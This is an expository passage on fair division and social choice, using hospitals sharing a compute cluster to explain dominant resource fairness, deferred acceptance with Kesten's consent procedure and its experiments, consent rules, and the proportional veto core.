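The guarantees have to be compatible. If the cluster has only processors, nobody can promise 60% of them to each hospital. But if it has more than one resource, each hospital can sometimes get well over half of the resource it needs most.

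### Dominant resource fairness

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for this situation in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). Their talk slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, include an example that fits the two hospitals. The cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of hospital A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of hospital B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

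1. Work out what share of each resource one task uses. A's task uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. B's uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory.
2. The resource with the largest share is that party's *dominant resource*. For A it is memory, and for B it is processors.
3. Raise everyone's share of their own dominant resource at the same rate until some resource runs out. When A has three tasks and B has two, A holds 12 of the 18 GB and B holds 6 of the 9 processors. Both dominant shares are 2/3, and no processors are left.
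4. Stop adding tasks for any party that needs the exhausted resource, and continue with the others. Both hospitals need processors, so the procedure ends.

| | Equal split | Dominant resource fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A's tasks | 2.25 | 3 |
| B's tasks | 1.5 | 2 |
| Processors in use | 6.75 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Memory in use | 10.5 of 18 GB | 14 of 18 GB |

The equal split gives each hospital 4.5 processors and 9 GB. A runs out of memory, B runs out of processors, and a quarter of the processors sit idle. Dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB of memory over, but neither hospital can use it without more processors.

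The guarantee holds for any number of parties. If each of n parties has a dominant share of 1/n, together they use at most n × 1/n of any resource, which is all of it. Step 3 can therefore always raise everyone's dominant share to at least 1/n. An equal split never gives anyone a larger dominant share than that, so nobody does worse than they would with a private cluster 1/n the size.

Other sensible-looking rules don't have this property. One such rule equalizes the sum of each party's shares of all the resources. In another example from Ghodsi and colleagues, a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB. The first user's tasks need 2 processors and 2 GB each, and the second user's need 1 processor and 2 GB. The rule gives the first user 15 tasks, but half the cluster would have run 17.5.

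Another option is a market in which each hospital starts with half of everything and trades at competitive prices. In the original example, A would end up with enough to run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. This is efficient, respects the guarantee and leaves nothing idle. But if B falsely claims that each of its tasks needs 2 GB instead of 1, it gets enough to run 1.8 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, no party can gain by misstating its needs.

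Such lies cause problems in practice. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to make their machines look busy.

### Limits of the guarantee

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that the rule assumes each party needs resources in fixed proportions. A hospital that could run the same model more slowly with less memory doesn't fit this assumption. The rule also treats resources as divisible. If the cluster has one spare block and each hospital's job needs all of it, the hospitals can't split it and would have to take turns or draw lots.

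A division can also be efficient at every moment and still produce a poor schedule. *Tight Worst-Case Completion-Time Bounds for Dominant Resource Fairness* (Blue, Im and Lindermayr, 2026) studies how long jobs take to finish under the rule. A small version of its main example has four machines and six jobs. Four jobs each need a different machine, and the other two each need all four machines at once. Every job would take an hour at full speed.

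Each machine then has three jobs to run. Dominant resource fairness runs all six jobs at a third of full speed, and they all finish after three hours. A scheduler given the jobs' lengths could run the four small jobs first, finish them in an hour, and then run the large ones in turn. The large jobs would finish two and three hours after the start. Five jobs finish earlier and the sixth finishes at the same time, so the fair schedule is Pareto-dominated.

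The gap grows with the number of separate resources, D. Blue and colleagues prove that, if all jobs are available at the start, the sum of completion times is at most 4√D + 1 times the best possible, and can reach 1 + √D times the best possible. Some other rules avoid this growth without knowing how long jobs will take, but at least one of them, proportional fairness, can reward lying about needs.

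The faster schedule gives the two large jobs nothing for the first hour, so a designer who has promised a minimum share at every moment can't use it. The schedule is still allowed if the designer has promised only that each job will finish no later than it would on a private cluster. It would help to know which guarantee the hospitals want.

### What AI clusters use

Dominant resource fairness is in ordinary use. Blue and colleagues note that two widely known cluster managers, Apache Mesos and Hadoop YARN, both include it. Volcano, another cluster scheduler, offers it for mixtures of jobs that make heavy use of processors, memory or GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), according to its documentation. Huawei Cloud's customer manual describes the same use.

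Volcano's example has 100 processors and 400 GB of memory. A task in job A needs 2 processors and 8 GB, or 2% of each resource. A task in job B needs 1 processor and 32 GB, or 8% of the memory. Giving the two jobs equal dominant shares therefore means running four of A's tasks for each of B's.

A share of the total GPUs may be less useful than it appears, because an AI job that needs eight GPUs in one machine can't use eight free ones scattered over eight machines. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) simulated 1,000 AI jobs on 64 GPUs in eight machines. Simple rules, such as first come, first served, kept only 45–67% of the GPUs busy and left as many as 156 jobs waiting for over half an hour. Mamirov's proposed schedulers, which weigh several aims at once, did better on throughput, waiting times and fairness. But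 treating fairness as one aim among several doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum.

### Priorities and deferred acceptance

Suppose three hospitals, H1, H2 and H3, each want one of three slots, a, b and c, on the cluster. Each slot has its own priority order. A hospital might come first for a slot because it paid for the machine, or because its staff can only work at that hour.

| | First | Second | Third |
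|---|---|---|---|
| H1's preferences | b | a | c |
| H2's preferences | a | b | c |
| H3's preferences | a | b | c |
| Priority for slot a | H1 | H3 | H2 |
| Priority for slots b and c | H2 | H1 | H3 |

*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, is the standard way to respect such priorities. Many cities use it to assign children to schools. Each party applies to its favorite item. The scheduler provisionally gives each item to the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections, and the assignments then become final.

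| Round | New applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 to b; H2 and H3 to a | H1 holds b; H3 holds a; H2 rejected |
| 2 | H2 to b | H2 holds b; H1 rejected |
| 3 | H1 to a | H1 holds a; H3 rejected |
| 4 | H3 to b | H2 keeps b; H3 rejected |
| 5 | H3 to c | H3 holds c |

H1 gets a, H2 gets b and H3 gets c. No hospital would rather have a slot that went to a hospital with lower priority for that slot. A party that did would have *justified envy*, which deferred acceptance never produces if the submitted rankings are truthful. Deferred acceptance also gives every party the best item it could get in any outcome without justified envy, and no party can do better by submitting a false ranking.

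Yet H1 and H2 would both gain by swapping, because each holds the other's first choice. H3's priority blocks the swap, because H3 prefers a to c and comes before H2 for a, so it would have justified envy if H2 took a. Blocking the swap gains H3 nothing, since it gets c either way. The deferred-acceptance outcome is already the best for every hospital among those that respect the priorities. With these rankings, the designer can't respect every priority and also be efficient.

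The loss is milder than in Sen's case because not everyone would prefer another outcome. H3 doesn't care whether the others swap. Knipe and Ortega (2025), in *Improvable Students in School Choice*, note that there is always at least one party that no improvement on deferred acceptance can help, which in this example is H3. No hospital was rejected from H3's slot, c, so no other hospital prefers it to the slot it has, and H3 has nothing to trade.

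The losses can still be large. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that, in 2006–07, about 4,300 eighth graders in New York City could have moved to a high school they preferred without hurting any other student.

### Swapping afterwards

The simplest remedy is to let H1 and H2 trade once the procedure is over. Cerrone and colleagues report that a court in Amsterdam rejected this for school places in 2015, because a student with a bad lottery number could use a trade to get ahead of someone with a better one who had no say in the trade. The court also expected that students would apply to popular schools they didn't want, just to have something to trade.

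The first objection applies to the hospitals because the swap would set aside H3's priority over H2 for slot a without H3's consent. In 2010 the economist Onur Kesten proposed asking for consent in such cases.

### Asking the holder to waive a priority

Kesten's procedure looks for *interrupters*, which are parties that hold an item, cause someone else to be turned away from it, and then lose it. H3 is one. It held slot a from round 1 to round 3, which caused H2 to be turned away. H2 then displaced H1 from b, and H1 displaced H3 from a.

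1. Before the run, ask each party whether it will waive any priority that turns out not to help it. The question has to come first because nobody knows yet who will be an interrupter.
2. Run deferred acceptance.
3. Find the last round in which a consenting interrupter lost the item it was holding. Take that item off the interrupter's list.
4. Run deferred acceptance again with the shorter list. Repeat until there are no consenting interrupters left.

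If H3 consents, slot a is removed from H3's list, leaving b and then c. In the new run, H1 applies to b, H2 to a and H3 to b. H1 has priority over H3 for b, so H3 applies to c, and the procedure ends. H1 and H2 both get their first choice, and H3 gets c as before.

H3 was bound to get c again, and a short argument shows why.

- The original outcome still respects every priority after the change. H3 didn't have slot a in it, and taking a off H3's list only removes a possible complaint.
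- Deferred acceptance gives everyone the best item available in any such outcome, so nobody does worse in the new run than in the old one.
- H3 can't do better either. If it could, leaving a off its list would have been a profitable lie in the ordinary procedure, and there are no profitable lies in that procedure.

The full procedure may repeat this many times, with different interrupters. Ortega and Arribillaga (2026), in *Justifiable Priority Violations*, credit Qianfeng Tang and Jingsheng Yu with proving in 2014 that even then, consent neither harms nor benefits the person who gives it. Consent here is therefore an unusually easy case in the debate about waivable rights, because refusing brings no loss that anyone could use as pressure.

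### What consent costs

Under Kesten's remedy, a truthful ranking is no longer always best. Suppose H2's real order is a, c, b, and everything else is the same. If H2 is truthful, H3 gets a and H1 gets b, their first choices, and H2 gets c. If H2 instead claims to rank b second, the scheduler receives the same rankings as in the original example. With H3's consent, H2 then gets a and H3 gets c.

The promise to H3 does not cover the effect of its consent on the rankings that other hospitals submit. Given the rankings submitted, consent did not hurt H3, because it would have got c anyway. But without H3's consent, the lie would have left H2 with b, its real last choice. H2 would then have had no reason to lie, and H3 would have got its first choice.

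To attempt this, H2 would need to know the others' rankings and priorities and correctly predict whether H3 will consent. Experiments are needed to find out whether people try such things and whether they consent at all.

### The first experiment: who consents?

Cerrone and colleagues divided 500 participants into groups of five. In each group, participants played students competing for five schools with one place each, over 20 rounds. A first choice earned 25 points and a last choice 3, with each point worth 0.25 euros. Participants could see everyone's preferences and priorities. They received no advice about how to rank the schools, but they knew that a waiver would never affect their own place and might help others.

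Some groups used ordinary deferred acceptance. The others used one of three versions of Kesten's procedure. Participants had to agree to a waiver in the first version, waived unless they objected in the second, and had no choice in the third.

| | Deferred acceptance | Active consent | Consent by default | Compulsory waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcomes | 6.0% | 43.9% | 54.8% | 80.4% |
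| Truthful rankings | 43.9% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Decisions to waive | – | 52.0% | 55.3% | All |

Making consent the default had very little effect. The difference of three percentage points disappeared in the more careful statistical analysis, though the gap was a little wider in the last ten rounds. The default may have mattered less than expected because participants faced the same box 20 times and had to make some decision each time.

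Participants kept a priority that was worthless to them in nearly half of all decisions. Some said they had forgotten to tick the box. Others wanted to test whether their place really stayed the same, or were retaliating against group members who they thought had refused. Cerrone and colleagues suspect the cause was distrust of the procedure more than spite. Hospitals that compete for patients might have more reason for spite.

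Participants were more truthful under Kesten's procedure, even though deferred acceptance is the one that guarantees nobody can gain by lying. In this set of preferences nobody could gain by lying under either procedure, so Cerrone and colleagues tested two more sets in which some could, with 470 other participants. Truthful rankings were again more common with active consent, at 70.3% against 54.7% in one set and 64.4% against 55.0% in the other. People may give up trying to manipulate the procedure because it is so complicated. Participants were less truthful under the compulsory version than under the voluntary ones, perhaps because their ranking was the only thing they still controlled.

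One of the five roles earned less under Kesten's procedure than under deferred acceptance. If everyone is truthful, that role gets its last choice under both procedures. It probably earned more under deferred acceptance only because more of the other participants misreported their preferences.

### The second experiment: parents

Parents choosing a school can't practice for 20 rounds. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools. Each person submitted one ranking of the schools and received a payment ranging from £55 for their first choice to £2 for their last. They knew their own priorities and how popular each school was, but not the other participants' full rankings.

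A third of the parents used deferred acceptance, and a third used a version of Kesten's procedure that assumes everyone consents. The remaining third used a rule that ignores priorities and makes the average assigned rank as good as possible.

| | Deferred acceptance | Kesten's procedure | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rankings | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Efficient outcomes | 0% | 2.6% | 8.3% |
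| Average choice received | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| People with justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |
| People hurt by their own false ranking | 13% | 27% | 41% |

Kesten's procedure caused more extra justified envy than chance would plausibly explain, while its small efficiency gains could easily be due to chance. Parents misreported their rankings about equally often under all three rules, and 88% had passed a test on how their rule worked. Nobody gained from a false ranking under deferred acceptance or Kesten's procedure, but a false ranking was about twice as likely to hurt the person who submitted it under Kesten's procedure. The students misreported as often as the parents and made far more obvious mistakes, such as not ranking their favorite school first when they were certain to get in.

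This result is much worse than the first experiment's. Freer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to honesty. When they replaced enough submitted rankings with true ones to make 70% truthful, 33% of outcomes were efficient, and at 90% truthful, 72% were. But honesty can't be the whole explanation, because the compulsory version in the first experiment made 80% of outcomes efficient with only 62% of rankings truthful. Group size probably matters too, since one false ranking among 18 people is enough to make the outcome inefficient.

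The repeated experiment is the better guide for a procedure that hospitals use every week, while the parents are the better guide for a single allocation that matters a great deal.

### When only some people consent

A swap may need several waivers at once. If it overrides five people's priorities and each person independently has a 52% chance of consenting, all five consent only about 4% of the time.

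Ortega and Arribillaga tested the effect on real rankings and priorities from Chile, where 64,893 children applied to enter primary or secondary school for 2026. They assumed the rankings were truthful and used the 52% consent rate from the first experiment.

| Applicants who do better than under deferred acceptance | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Kesten's procedure, everyone consents | 720 | 2,897 |
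| Kesten's procedure, 52% consent | 47 | 144 |
| Ortega and Arribillaga's procedure | 349 | 412 |

When about half of the applicants consented, only 5–7% as many benefited as when all of them did. Voluntary waivers are therefore likely to produce modest gains unless nearly everyone agrees.

Ortega and Arribillaga prove that no consent-based procedure that leaves everyone at least as well off as deferred acceptance can meet all three of these conditions: it never harms people for consenting, it never leaves unused an improvement that the waivers permit, and it reaches a fully efficient outcome whenever the waivers make one possible. In their example, a student who refuses consent gets her second choice through a three-way trade. If she consents, a fully efficient outcome becomes possible, but it gives her only her third choice, so the procedure must either forgo that outcome or harm her for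 consenting.

### Overriding a priority without consent

Their own procedure overrides a priority without asking for consent, but only if the holder gains from the change or could not have gained from any improvement on deferred acceptance. They call such violations *justifiable*. They want to avoid overriding the priority of someone who gains nothing from the chosen improvement but could have gained from a different one.

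H3 could never have gained, so the swap between H1 and H2 is justifiable even if H3 says no. When deferred acceptance is inefficient, some justifiable improvement always exists, but it may not be possible to reach full efficiency this way. In simulated markets of 50 to 200 students, the procedure reached full efficiency in 63–91% of cases, while Kesten's procedure with 52% consent did so in fewer than 9%.

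Ortega and Arribillaga's rule seems reasonable for a school authority, but it replaces a right to refuse with a judgment about who has grounds for complaint. H3 might distrust the calculation, or might have paid for the machine on the understanding that it could not lose its place in the queue without agreeing. A designer who told the hospitals that they could refuse should ask them whether they consent.

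### What these adjustments can't fix

An outcome can be efficient and still look unfair. *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six students and six single-place schools. Deferred acceptance gives one student a first choice, another a second choice, and so on down to a sixth choice. A different assignment would give five students their first choice and the other a second choice. But the student who drops to a second choice is the one who had a first choice under deferred acceptance, so the original outcome is efficient and Kesten's procedure does not change it.

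These adjustments also don't help groups that come last in every priority order. Suppose every slot's priority order puts all teaching hospitals above all rural ones. A teaching hospital that wanted a rural hospital's place would already have got it through its higher priority. No teaching hospital therefore wants to trade with a rural one, and every swap stays within one group. Ortega and colleagues prove that under any adjustment that makes nobody worse off than under deferred acceptance, each school keeps the same mix of advantaged and marginalized students. A designer who wants to change that mix has to change the priorities.

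Kesten's procedure may also help far fewer students than it could. Knipe and Ortega construct cases in which all but one of the students could gain, yet the procedure makes only one swap, between two of them. They propose choosing the trades that help the most students, but finding those trades takes a lot of computation in large markets, and the method ignores priorities when choosing them.

### Flanders

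The Flemish part of Belgium has come closest to using Kesten's procedure. A May 2019 decree requires that, after the final assignment, no students hold places at each other's higher choice. Deferred acceptance can break this rule, as H1 and H2 show. Cerrone and colleagues report that the Flemish education ministry had tried several times to introduce Kesten's procedure and was waiting for a legal reform to begin. In June 2025, Ortega and colleagues described its introduction as scheduled, but in March 2026 Freer and colleagues called it only a candidate for use there.

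## Set how much each group can veto

A priority or a right over one's own records belongs to a named party. But when a group chooses one option for all its members, the designer also has to decide how many people it takes to veto an option.

Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) use this case to argue that the best choice depends on what the group is choosing. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would keep opposing *b*. If they are meeting times, *b* is probably better, since *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the fighting.

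Under majority rule, the 60 get option a, and the other 40 can't exclude anything. Under unanimity rule, one person can block any change, which may leave the group with the default. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, prefer a majority vote in which each member also has a veto, but that still lets one person stop the other 99. Between these extremes, a designer can let larger groups exclude more options.

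### Letting others overrule a verdict about oneself

Some decisions are about who qualifies for something. Suppose five hospitals are deciding which of them may run a model on a shared network, and each says yes or no to every hospital, including itself. Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, analyze *consent rules* for such cases. A consent rule has two quotas, s and t:

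- A hospital that says yes to itself qualifies if at least s hospitals, counting itself, say yes to it. Otherwise it doesn't qualify.
- A hospital that says no to itself stays out if at least t hospitals, counting itself, say no to it. Otherwise it qualifies anyway.

| s | t | Result with five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Each hospital decides for itself |
| 2 | 1 | A hospital needs one other supporter to qualify, but can always stay out |
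| 3 | 3 | The majority decides, and a hospital's vote on itself counts like any other |
| 5 | 1 | Any hospital can keep any other out |

The second row resembles the rules for running for office in many democracies, where a candidate needs some supporters but not a majority.

The quotas can't both be high. Yang and Dimitrov (2016) explain in *How hard is it to control a group?* that with n voters, s + t must be at most n + 2, or gaining a supporter could make a candidate stop qualifying. Suppose the five hospitals set both quotas at 4. If hospital A and two others say no to A, they are one short of the quota for keeping A out, so A qualifies against its will. If A then switches to yes, it has three supporters, one short of the quota for qualifying, so it no longer qualifies.

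Samet and Schmeidler prove that consent rules are the only rules that meet three conditions: extra support never hurts anyone, the verdict on each hospital depends only on what people say about that hospital, and swapping the hospitals' names changes nothing else. Their 1998 working paper of the same title adds a fourth condition, that asking who qualifies and asking who doesn't must give the same answer, which makes the two quotas equal. None of the conditions includes a right to decide about oneself, yet they allow a rule to give a person's own verdict special weight. Cho and Moreno-Ternero derive the same family of rules from different conditions in *On reaching social consent*.

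A low quota brings back the conflict with efficiency. Suppose each of the five hospitals wants to run the model, wants none of the others to, and judges an outcome by how many of the five verdicts it likes. If each decides for itself, all five run the model and each likes only one verdict, whereas each would like four if none ran it. Raising the quota to 2 doesn't solve this. If the hospitals sit in a circle and each supports itself and the next one, every hospital has two supporters and qualifies. Each then likes two verdicts, but would like three if nobody qualified.

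Ju (2004) proves in *Rights and Consent* that this is a general problem, even when people's preferences have a very simple form. The only efficient rules that treat people symmetrically and decide each question separately are majority rule and rules very close to it. Under these rules, a person's own view can do little more than break ties. A designer who wants more self-determination than that has to rely on people's attitudes. Samet and Schmeidler point out that self-determination is efficient if everyone cares most about their own status and only secondarily about other people's, because any other outcome would go against at least one person's view of their own status, and that person would like it less.

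### Striking options out

Consent rules decide a separate yes-or-no question about each party. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto* in 1978 for choosing among several options. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list, so there is one more option than there are voters. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, until only one is left.

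| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | w | w | y |
| Second choice | x | x | x |
| Third choice | y | z | z |
| Fourth choice | z | y | w |

In this example, P1 strikes out z, P2 strikes out y, and P3 strikes out w. That leaves x, which is everyone's second choice. A majority vote would have chosen w, the first choice of two people and the last choice of the third.

Unlike a unanimity rule, this procedure doesn't favor the status quo. The status quo is one option on the list, and a voter who dislikes it can veto it, so nobody can preserve it just by refusing to agree.

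If voters strike out options sincerely and everyone prefers one option to another, the procedure never leaves the less preferred one. Suppose it left c, although everyone preferred d. Somebody must have struck out d while c was still on the list. But sincere voters strike out the remaining option they like least, so that person liked d less than c, which contradicts the assumption. The argument doesn't depend on how many strikes each voter has.

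The result can depend on who goes first. Suppose two hospitals are choosing among three versions of a model, and each in turn strikes out the remaining version it ranks lowest. Hospital A ranks them old, new, experimental, and hospital B ranks them new, old, experimental. If A goes first, it strikes out the experimental version, B strikes out the old one, and they get the new one. If B goes first, they get the old one. The hospital that goes first uses its strike on the version both rank last, so the other hospital gets its first choice.

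Ianovski and Kondratev propose *veto by consumption* to remove this advantage. Every option starts at the same size, and all voters "eat" their least preferred remaining option at the same speed. The last option to disappear wins. In the example, the hospitals finish the experimental version together. Then A eats the new version while B eats the old one, so the two versions tie.

### The proportional veto core

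Voting by veto lets each person strike out one option and requires exactly one more option than there are people. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to coalitions, with any number of people and options. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* states the principle that x% of the voters should be able to block roughly x% of the outcomes.

Suppose there are n people and m options. A coalition of s people *blocks* an option c if there is a set of options B such that:

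- every member of the coalition prefers every option in B to c, and
- B contains more than a share 1 − s/n of all the options.

The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no coalition blocks. With n participants and m options, a coalition of s participants can exclude the largest whole number of options strictly below its proportional share, ms/n. The coalition blocks an option c if every member prefers every option in some set B to c and the coalition can exclude everything outside B, since the result must then come from B.

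With ten people and ten options, three people can exclude two options. If all three rank y and z as the two worst, they prefer the other eight to both. Eight options are 80% of the list, and they need more than 70%, so they block y and z. They can't exclude a third option, because seven options are exactly 70%.

The coalition of everyone has s = n, so its threshold is zero, and it blocks c if there is at least one option that everyone prefers to c. The core therefore never contains a strictly Pareto-dominated option.

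In the group of 100 with three options, the 40 people can exclude one option, since 3 × 40/100 is 1.2, and they exclude a. Everyone prefers b to c, which removes c and leaves only b in the core. But 60 people ranked a first, so a rule that always chooses from the core can't also guarantee a majority its first choice.

The members of a coalition must all prefer the same set of options to the one they exclude. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that every option can be excluded if each member need only prefer enough options, even different ones. Suppose two people rank three options a, b, c and c, b, a. The first person excludes c, and the second excludes a. The first also prefers a to b, and the second prefers c to b, so under the looser definition they could together exclude b, leaving no options.

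Giving everyone more veto power can also leave no options. If ten people are choosing among ten options, each has a different last choice, and each can exclude one option, they may exclude all ten. Moulin proved that if a rule gives equal power to groups of equal size and always leaves an option, it can't exclude more than the proportional rule does.

### Why some option always remains

We can prove that the core is never empty with a longer version of voting by veto, which Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) call Serial Veto in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*.

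1. Give each of the m options n tokens, and give each of the n people m strikes. There are then as many strikes as tokens.
2. People use their strikes in any fixed order. Each strike removes one token from the person's least preferred option among those that still have tokens.
3. The option that loses the very last token wins.

Suppose a coalition of s people blocks the winner, c. Then they all prefer every option in some set B to c, and fewer than ms/n options, including c, are outside B. Because c keeps at least one token until the final strike, coalition members always have an option available that they like less than anything in B, so they never strike an option in B. All their ms strikes must therefore remove tokens from options outside B, but those options have fewer than n × ms/n = ms tokens between them. So no coalition can block the winner, and the core contains at least one option.

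Conversely, any option in the core can win this kind of vote if people take their turns in the right order, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out.

The strikes also provide a way to test whether an option is in the core without checking every coalition, which would be impractical for 1,000 people. An option is in the core exactly when people could spend all their strikes on options they like no better than it, without any option receiving more than n strikes. In the example with P1, P2 and P3, each person has four strikes and each option can take three. Option x is in the core because P1 can put three strikes on z, P2 three on y and P3 three on w, and each can put their last strike on x, which gives every option exactly three. Option w is not in the core because it is P3's least favorite, so P3 would have to put all four strikes on it. Ianovski and Kondratev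 run this test quickly for large groups using a standard method for computing flows through a network.

### Why this does not contradict Sen

The proof covers every possible profile, and the core respects the Pareto principle. This doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because the theorem is about people who are decisive over particular pairs of options, and the proportional veto doesn't make anyone decisive. It gives each group an amount of blocking power to use on whatever its members like least, but no say over any named private matter.

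In the original hospital case, two hospitals share one cluster and have three options, so each can exclude one. Hospital A excludes a run on B's records, and hospital B excludes an idle cluster. That leaves a run on A's records, which is efficient. But A loses the right it had under Sen's conditions to keep the cluster idle instead of running the model on its own records. A could block the run only if it preferred both other options to it, and it prefers only one.

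The same thing happens if each hospital has its own machine. There are then four options, and the core contains only a run at A. Gibbard's rule for waiving rights gave the same odd result.

The definition depends only on a coalition's size, not on whose records the model would read. If some matters should belong to one party, the designer has to take them off the list before people vote on the rest. Sen's conflict can then return, because people may still care about each other's private decisions.

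### What a lone person loses

With 1,000 people and 10 options, a group needs more than 1,000/10 members, so at least 101, to exclude one option. A patient who finds one use of the records intolerable needs 100 others to join in excluding it. One person can exclude an option alone only if there are more options than people.

A single new member can therefore make a large difference. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, four voters choose among five options, and then a fifth voter joins.

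| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b |
| 5 (joins later) | c, a, d, b, e |

With four voters, any k of them can exclude k options. Voter 1 excludes a, and voter 4 excludes b. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer b, c and e to d, so they exclude d. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer b and e to c, so they exclude c, which leaves only e.

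Once voter 5 joins, a group of k voters can exclude only k − 1 options, so no voter can exclude an option alone. The core grows to b, c, d and e. It still includes e, although voter 5 ranks it last.

The core may also contain many options. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings for 100 voters and 10 options, the core contained 58% of the options on average. Real preferences aren't random, but a designer will usually need another rule, such as veto by consumption, to choose one option.

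The majority gives up some power too. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) notes that, under the core, a simple majority can veto half the options. If 51 of 100 people rank ten options identically, they can veto their five worst but can't guarantee that their favorite wins.

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of rules that lets a designer choose how to balance these two aims. Each voter gives one point to each of their k favorite options, then casts k vetoes. A veto starts at the voter's worst remaining option. If that option has no points, the veto eliminates it and moves to the voter's next-worst option. Otherwise, it takes away one point and stops. If k equals the number of options, every option starts with a point from every voter, and the rule becomes the token procedure used in the proof.

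To measure how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one, Kizilkaya and Kempe treat people and options as points in space, where a greater distance means that an option suits a person less. The rule uses only people's rankings, not the distances, so it can choose an option whose total distance from everyone is larger than necessary. The last column below gives the largest possible ratio of that total to the lowest total any option has. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance.

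| k, with 10 options and 1,000 people | Smallest group sure to exclude its shared last choice | Worst-case total distance, compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 times |
| 2 | 501 | 5 times |
| 5 | 201 | 11 times |
| 10 | 101 | 19 times |

These are worst cases, so they don't mean that a full proportional veto would usually make people 19 times worse off. But the extra protection may not do much for the person who fares worst. When Kizilkaya and Kempe measured an outcome by its distance from the person farthest from it, the worst case was 3 times the best possible distance for every k. They leave open why this measure shows no benefit from protecting minorities.

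### Adding similar options

Each group can veto a share of the options on the list, so whoever writes the list can change what a group is able to block. Suppose 1,000 residents are voting on a data center, and 899 oppose it. If the only options are "build" and "don't build," the opponents can exclude "build." Now suppose the developer replaces "build" with nine versions that differ only in the color of the fence. The list now has ten options, so the 101 supporters can exclude one, and they exclude "don't build." The 899 opponents can exclude only eight of the nine versions. The core is never empty, so at least one version of the data center remains.

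This is a serious weakness for any procedure in which an interested party drafts the options. Mueller's requirement that each voter propose exactly one option helps a good deal, because if a minority proposes near copies of the same plan, the other voters have more strikes than there are copies. A majority could still propose more copies than the other voters can strike. The designer could merge options that differ only in trivial ways, but somebody would then have to judge which differences are trivial.

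But ignoring duplicates altogether can leave a minority unable to veto a statement that insults it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Some voting rules count options as one if every voter sees them as interchangeable. Under such a rule, the 99 neutral statements count as one, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. If all the copies count, the insult is only 1% of the list, and a small minority can exclude it.

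The 99 copies are useful here because they reflect how often the model produces a neutral statement, whereas the fence colors reflect only what the developer wanted. Chooi and colleagues weigh options by their share of a probability distribution instead of counting them, which fixes in advance how much weight each kind of option carries. The people involved then have to accept the distribution, and they may disagree about it as much as they would about a list of options.

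### Strategic vetoes

People can sometimes do better by striking out an option that isn't their worst. In the example of the three model versions, suppose hospital A goes first and knows B's ranking. If A is sincere, it strikes out the experimental version, and the hospitals end up with the new one, A's second choice. If A strikes out the new version instead, B strikes out the experimental one, which leaves the old version, A's first choice.

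The trick is risky because if B actually prefers the experimental version to the old one, B will strike out the old version, leaving only A's last choice.

Ianovski and Kondratev cite several results from around 1980 that make such tactics less worrying. If all voters are equally good at planning ahead, the outcome corresponds to one that sincere voting would produce. In this example, it is the outcome of sincere voting in the opposite order. Both the old and the new winner are in the core, so the tactic changes which acceptable option wins but doesn't bring back one that a coalition could block.

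People can use similar tactics if they submit rankings and the procedure reports the whole core. Here the core contains the old and new versions. If A falsely ranks the new version last, only the old one remains. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that this kind of lie can help a pessimist, who judges a set of possible results by its worst member, and that a computer can find such lies quickly. This kind of lie never helps an optimist, who judges the set by its best member.

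### Divided groups, ranked lists and sets of rules

A coalition's power also depends on how closely its members agree. Suppose again that three of ten people have y and z as their two worst options out of ten, but one of them then decides that x is worse than y. The three now agree on only seven options that are better than y, one fewer than they need to exclude it. They can exclude y again if a fourth person also prefers those seven options to y, because a coalition of four needs to agree on only seven.

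Micha and Kizilkaya study this loss when the result is a ranked list instead of a single winner. Older theory dealt mainly with groups that want to get options onto a list. It guaranteed a group a proportional number of places only if all its members ranked the same set of options above everything else, so the guarantee disappeared if one member ranked a single outside option above any of that set. Micha and Kizilkaya's guarantee instead falls by at most one place for each outside option that disrupts the agreement, and they prove that no uniformly smaller loss is always possible. Reversing all the rankings turns this into a guarantee about keeping unwanted options away from the top.

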